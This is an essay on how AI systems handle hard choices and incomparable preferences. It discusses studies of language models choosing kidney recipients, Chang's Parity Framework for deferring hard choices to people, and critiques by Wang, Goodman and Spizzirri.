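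A machine may not know whether the woman's set of weights runs from 0.3 to 0.7 or only from 0.4 to 0.6, and asking her about larger or smaller improvements would help to settle that. Benavoli and colleagues build this uncertainty into their remedy by giving the robot a probability distribution over several utility functions at once. They think that people in machine learning often confuse imprecise learning with learning about imprecise preferences. With enough suitable answers, the robot becomes less uncertain about each function, but the functions still rank A and B differently.

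## How AI systems treat hard choices, and proposed designs

A machine that had learned both of the woman's utility functions would still have to do something when they rank staying near her parents (A) and research abroad (B) differently. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several designs for such cases. People already ask language models about hard choices, and researchers have measured how often the models decline to choose.

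### Language models and the kidney cases

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, the kind of question McElfresh and colleagues had asked people. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3. All nine date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so current models may behave differently.

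In one test, each model chose one patient from each of 14 pairs, and judged every pair 60 times. Among people, 17% of answers went against the majority. The models with reported figures departed from their own most common answers 0.2% to 6% of the time. The 17% reflects disagreement between people, so it doesn't show that people waver more than models. One person answering 60 times might be very consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair when a single system answers questions that many people would otherwise have answered.

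Another test bears more directly on gaps in preferences because it added a third answer, "Flip a coin". People in McElfresh and colleagues' first study chose to flip a coin in 30% of their answers, but the models rarely did. Four models never chose it at either the lowest or the highest temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it almost every time at the highest temperature, but much of the time their output at that setting was gibberish. Dickerson and colleagues also tried other wordings for the third answer, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", and they conclude that models rarely express indecision even when they have a way to do so.

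Three models chose to flip a coin slightly more often when they judged each pair of patients without seeing their earlier answers. Under that condition, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin flip every time for two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. But people also flip coins over small differences in drinking, even though they can say which patient they would pick, so these coin flips are poor evidence of a gap in preferences.

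A model can also answer firmly without having a stable ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its choice in 6 of the 14 pairs when the questions came in a different order, and Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in 5 when the two patients swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choice. Nearly all the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependants. By Cailloux and Destercke's definition, a preference has to survive irrelevant changes such as reordering the questions or swapping the patients, so many of the firm answers did not express preferences.

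A further experiment used eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or recovering from skin cancer. Each model compared every pair 30 times. Someone with a fixed ranking of the eight would choose the top kind in 100% of its comparisons, and the others in 86, 71, 57, 43, 29, 14 and 0% of theirs. DeepSeek-R1's figures were 100, 81, 72, 53, 47, 31, 16 and 0%, very close to those for a total ranking by age, then drinking, then health.

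Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro looked just as decisive when they judged each pair without seeing their earlier answers. But when a young patient who drank often and an old patient who rarely drank were equally healthy, both models chose whichever one the question called Patient A. Someone who saw the patients in only one order would have mistaken this for a firm preference. The two-sided test, with better health as the improvement, could help show whether the models treated the two patients as equal or had no ranking of them.

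Even a model that called a choice hard would not necessarily act as if it were. Wang points out that language models can describe a choice as hard, but a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona isn't choosing between real-world options.

### Teaching a model to hesitate

Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 answers from 132 people who had the option to flip a coin, then tested them on ten more answers from each person. After this training, the models often expressed indecision, which none of them had done before. Their accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 41–46% to 56–66%.

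The trained models still gave undecided answers in the wrong cases. More than 60% of those answers came where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. If these people chose to flip a coin as often as those in McElfresh and colleagues' first study, a model that chose coin flips at random would have matched a person's coin flip about 30% of the time. The trained models may have done only a little better.

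However, the trained models may have performed badly partly because they had no information about whose answer they were predicting, and people may hesitate over different pairs. A simple neural network trained on everyone's answers predicted 67% correctly. When Dickerson and colleagues trained a similar network on 20 answers from one person, it correctly predicted 76% of that person's other 20 answers. Showing the larger language models 20 of a person's answers without further training helped little, and none of them got above 55%.

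### Handing the choice to a person

A designer could have a machine stop and ask whenever it finds no best option. Chang (2025) proposes such a design, the Parity Framework, in a workshop draft titled *Aligning AI with Human Values*. She argues that current systems allow only three good outputs: take one option, take the other, or toss a coin between them. Her design adds "hard choice" as a fourth.

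In her example, a hiring program finds that two candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun is more productive, while Bing is more creative and a better colleague. The program refers the choice to the hiring committee. If the committee commits to productivity, the program gives productivity just enough extra weight to rank Arun higher, and uses the new weight for later candidates. If the committee only drifts into choosing Arun, the program records the choice but continues to treat similar pairs as hard.

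Suppose the machine applies this to the woman's scores and allows any weight for family between 0.3 and 0.7. A is better than B only if the weight is above 0.5, so the machine reports a hard choice. If she commits herself to her parents, the smallest change that ranks A first is to raise the bottom of the range to just above 0.5. The machine will then also rank A above the part-time post near her parents (scores 6 and 5), a choice it would previously have called hard. But if the post abroad pays an extra 500 euros a year, it beats A at any weight below about 0.58, and the choice becomes hard again. It would be odd if 500 euros could reopen a commitment to one's parents. The machine therefore also needs a measure of how strong her commitment is, which the rule of making the smallest possible change doesn't provide.

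Chang insists that the commitment must be real. If the committee only pretended to commit to productivity, the program would stop reporting some choices that were still hard for the committee and start reporting others that were easy. For the same reason, the program can't replace the committee by predicting, even perfectly, what the committee would commit to.

An observer, however, can't tell commitment from drift, because Arun gets the job either way. The program has to rely on what the committee reports, and the way it asks may affect the answer. Goodman cites research by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showing that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. They may rank two things differently when choosing between them than when putting a price on each.

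Handing over hard choices also takes time. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects said 3% of the time that they couldn't rank two gambles. If the same share of an AI system's decisions were hard, a system that made 1,000 decisions a day would ask for help 30 times a day. A self-driving car that chose its path ten times a second would ask 18 times a minute. Chang accepts that her design may be too slow for some uses. She thinks it should be, because a machine should not make the final decision in areas full of hard choices, such as prison sentences and foster care. This is a good answer for prison sentences but not for cars, which must act before anyone can reply.

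People can sometimes avoid the delay by choosing a rule in advance. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. They simulated hundreds of allocation policies and recorded each one's effects on total deaths, differences between regions and transport distance. Policymakers could then choose among the policies that no other policy beat on one measure without doing worse on another. Once they have chosen, a formula ranks the patients for every liver, and nobody has to weigh the values again.

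Chang would object that weights that work well in a few test cases may work badly in new ones, because how much a value matters depends on the situation. Policymakers can reduce this risk by reviewing the rule as results come in, but they cannot remove it. Even so, when a decision takes a fraction of a second, people come closest to making it themselves by choosing the rule in advance.

The Parity Framework was still at an early stage in 2025, when engineers were building versions based on mathematics by the philosopher Kit Fine. This mathematics represents approximate differences in value between options instead of giving each option a value. Chang wants machines to serve human values, not preferences, because a narcissist might keep his preferences no matter how clearly he thought about them. But a machine that serves preferences could also use the fourth output. She accepts that the design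 may be useful even if her account of hard choices is wrong.

### Listing the options or picking one

A machine can also show a person every option that no other option beats and let her choose among them. This works well when the list is short, but the list grows quickly with the number of criteria. If 100 options have random and unrelated scores, on average about 5 are unbeaten with two criteria, 14 with three and 44 with five. The machine can shorten the list if she can say roughly how much one criterion matters compared with another.

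If the machine has to act, it can pick any maximal option, such as A or B. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often seems unfitting in cases like that of Sartre's student. Chang holds that two foster homes being on a par is never enough by itself to justify choosing between them by tossing a coin.

Many people in the kidney survey disagreed, at least about kidneys, since they chose a coin flip over picking a patient. People who object to tossing a coin between the two homes probably want someone to have thought about the child and to take responsibility for the decision. They can't object that the coin leads to a worse result, because by assumption neither home is better. A machine that weighed the two homes for longer before picking one might not satisfy them either.

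The way a machine picks matters more when it makes the same kind of decision many times. Suppose a hospital always listed the older patient first, as Patient A, and used one of the models that chose whoever was called Patient A. The older patient would be chosen every time the model had no better reason to choose, though nobody had decided that older patients should be favored. Tossing a coin in those cases would avoid this.

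### Norms for a role

Tan and colleagues would change the goal of an AI system. They think learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. In other cases, they think the system should follow norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant rather than the preferences of whoever is using it.

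This suits the woman well if she only wants advice. A good assistant can explain what she would give up in each future, point out things she has overlooked, and help with whichever one she chooses. It can do all of this without ranking A and B, so the gap in her preferences causes no difficulty.

But norms can conflict too. Spizzirri (2026) writes in *The Specification Trap* that the instruction "Be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it. If the woman asks the assistant which future it would choose, one norm may require a frank answer and another may require the assistant not to influence such a personal decision. A system that allocates kidneys can't avoid taking sides, because somebody has to receive the kidney.

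The best reply is that norms can specify a procedure as well as a goal. People who disagree about how much age and dependants should count may still agree to give a donated kidney to whoever has waited longest. That rule makes a trade-off, since it ignores how long each patient is likely to live, but the people affected would have agreed to it openly. However, two patients may have waited equally long, and unforeseen cases will eventually come up. Norms can therefore reduce the number of hard choices a machine faces, but can't remove all of them.

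### A system that settles its own objectives

A person with no preference between two options can sometimes form one by deliberating, even if she learns nothing new about either. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do the same. He calls this the *resolution problem*, and thinks it would remain even if the agents could recognise hard choices. An agent can pick an option arbitrarily, but to resolve the choice it would have to change its own objectives, and Wang says it lacks the autonomy to do so.

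Such a change is easy to program. A machine that allows any weight on family from 0.3 to 0.7 could replace that range with 0.6 and rank A first. But it could equally use 0.4 and rank B first. Unless there is a reason to favour 0.6, the choice is arbitrary, even though the machine then treats it as one of its values.

On Chang's own account, reasons cannot guide a person in deciding what to commit herself to, so the woman's commitment to her parents may be no better supported than the machine's 0.6. The important difference is that the life is hers. If she settles on 0.6, she forms a preference about her own future, whereas a machine that settles on 0.6 would be acting on a preference she does not have. The machine would also apply this weight to her later decisions, where it might override preferences she does have.

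Wang calls the trade-offs in giving AI this much autonomy opaque. A system that resolves its own hard choices would not have to keep interrupting people, and it might be more consistent than one that picks at random each time. Chang's treatment of drift suggests a way to get some of that consistency with less risk. The machine could record each choice and repeat it in similar cases, while still marking those cases as hard so that a person can reverse it.

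### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman thinks no design could overcome these difficulties. He argues that every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. When options are on a par, no such number can represent how they compare. He concludes that only people can resolve hard choices, which they do by committing themselves.

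His main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose that a program estimates each applicant's chance of doing well in a job, and that half of one group of applicants would do well but only a fifth of another group would. We might ask the program to meet two requirements:

- *Calibration*: of the applicants in each group to whom it gives a 30% chance, 30% should do well, and the same for every other figure.
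- *Balance*: applicants who would do well should get the same average estimate in both groups, and so should those who would not.

The average estimate is *x* for applicants who would do well and *y* for those who would not. Calibration implies that the average estimate in each group equals the share who would do well, so 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so only a program that never makes a mistake can meet all the requirements. Goodman cites a general proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that such requirements usually conflict. He concludes that different conceptions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

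The proof that designers must give something up does not show that the requirements are on a par, since someone could accept the proof and still think that calibration matters more. Goodman also relies on the fact that people still disagree about fairness, with respectable arguments on several sides. This makes parity more plausible, but reasonable people also disagree about questions that have a correct answer.

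Goodman's argument about objective functions also moves too quickly. The number used in training measures how well a system does its task, which need not be ranking options. It could, for example, measure errors in predicting when a person will say that a choice is hard. Dickerson and colleagues trained their models by an ordinary method of this kind, and the models learned to answer "Flip a coin", though often in the wrong cases. Goodman has shown that a machine can't represent parity by giving each option a single score, but he hasn't ruled out other ways of representing it. Chang, whose theory he uses, concludes that engineers should redesign AI to recognise hard choices.

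His claim that only people can commit themselves is stronger, at least for choices about their own lives. Suppose a machine predicts that the woman will commit herself to her parents and books her a house near them. Even if the prediction is accurate, she has not made the commitment. This limits who may make such a choice, but a machine can still recognise that the choice is hard, describe the options, and help her carry out her decision once she has made it. Goodman himself expects AI systems to apply a conception of fairness after people have committed themselves to it.

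### Weighting, picking or deferring

Spizzirri accepts that a machine can represent several values without combining them into one score. He argues that this only postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually choose among the options that no other beats. It can weight the values implicitly, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. He thinks implicit weighting brings back the single scale the design was meant to avoid, and arbitrary picking abandons the claim to be aligned with human values. Asking every time is too slow, and in his view it also brings back the problem that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose.

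Spizzirri adopts Isaiah Berlin's view that no correct weights exist, and infers that no utility function can fully represent human values. That conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of a common measure alone. But his argument about action requires only that a person can't rank some pairs, and that may well be true of the woman.

His list of methods is fair, but each method, starting with weighting, is easier to defend than he suggests. If the machine picks B for the woman, its choice fits every family weight below 0.5, so it has not adopted any particular weight. It could also have picked the part-time post that scored 6 and 5, which no weighting ranks first. A single choice therefore does not require a hidden scale. The charge of using a hidden scale is more accurate for a machine that makes many such choices by a fixed rule, as the liver formula does, but there the weights are open and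 people chose them.

Arbitrary picking would abandon alignment only if alignment required more than respecting the preferences a person has. The machine would still rule out every future that she considers worse than another available one, so it would not choose A when A+ was available. It would pick arbitrarily only among the remaining options, between which she has no preference. She may mind very much that a machine made the choice, but that is a reason to ask her first and does not show that the machine picked the wrong option.

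The machine only needs to ask about hard decisions that matter enough and leave time for an answer. If the woman says she will stay with her parents, the machine has reason to help her because the decision is hers. It need not treat her answer as evidence of some deeper truth about her values. There is still a gap between what people choose and what they ought to choose, but it existed before she asked a machine for help.

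Spizzirri proposes a specification of values that the process it governs can keep revising. He argues that a system falls into the trap only when its specification stops changing, and he leaves open whether anyone can build a system that avoids it. Such a system could correct its mistakes and learn from the woman's later commitments. But it would still have to weight, pick or ask on the day she must accept or decline the post abroad.
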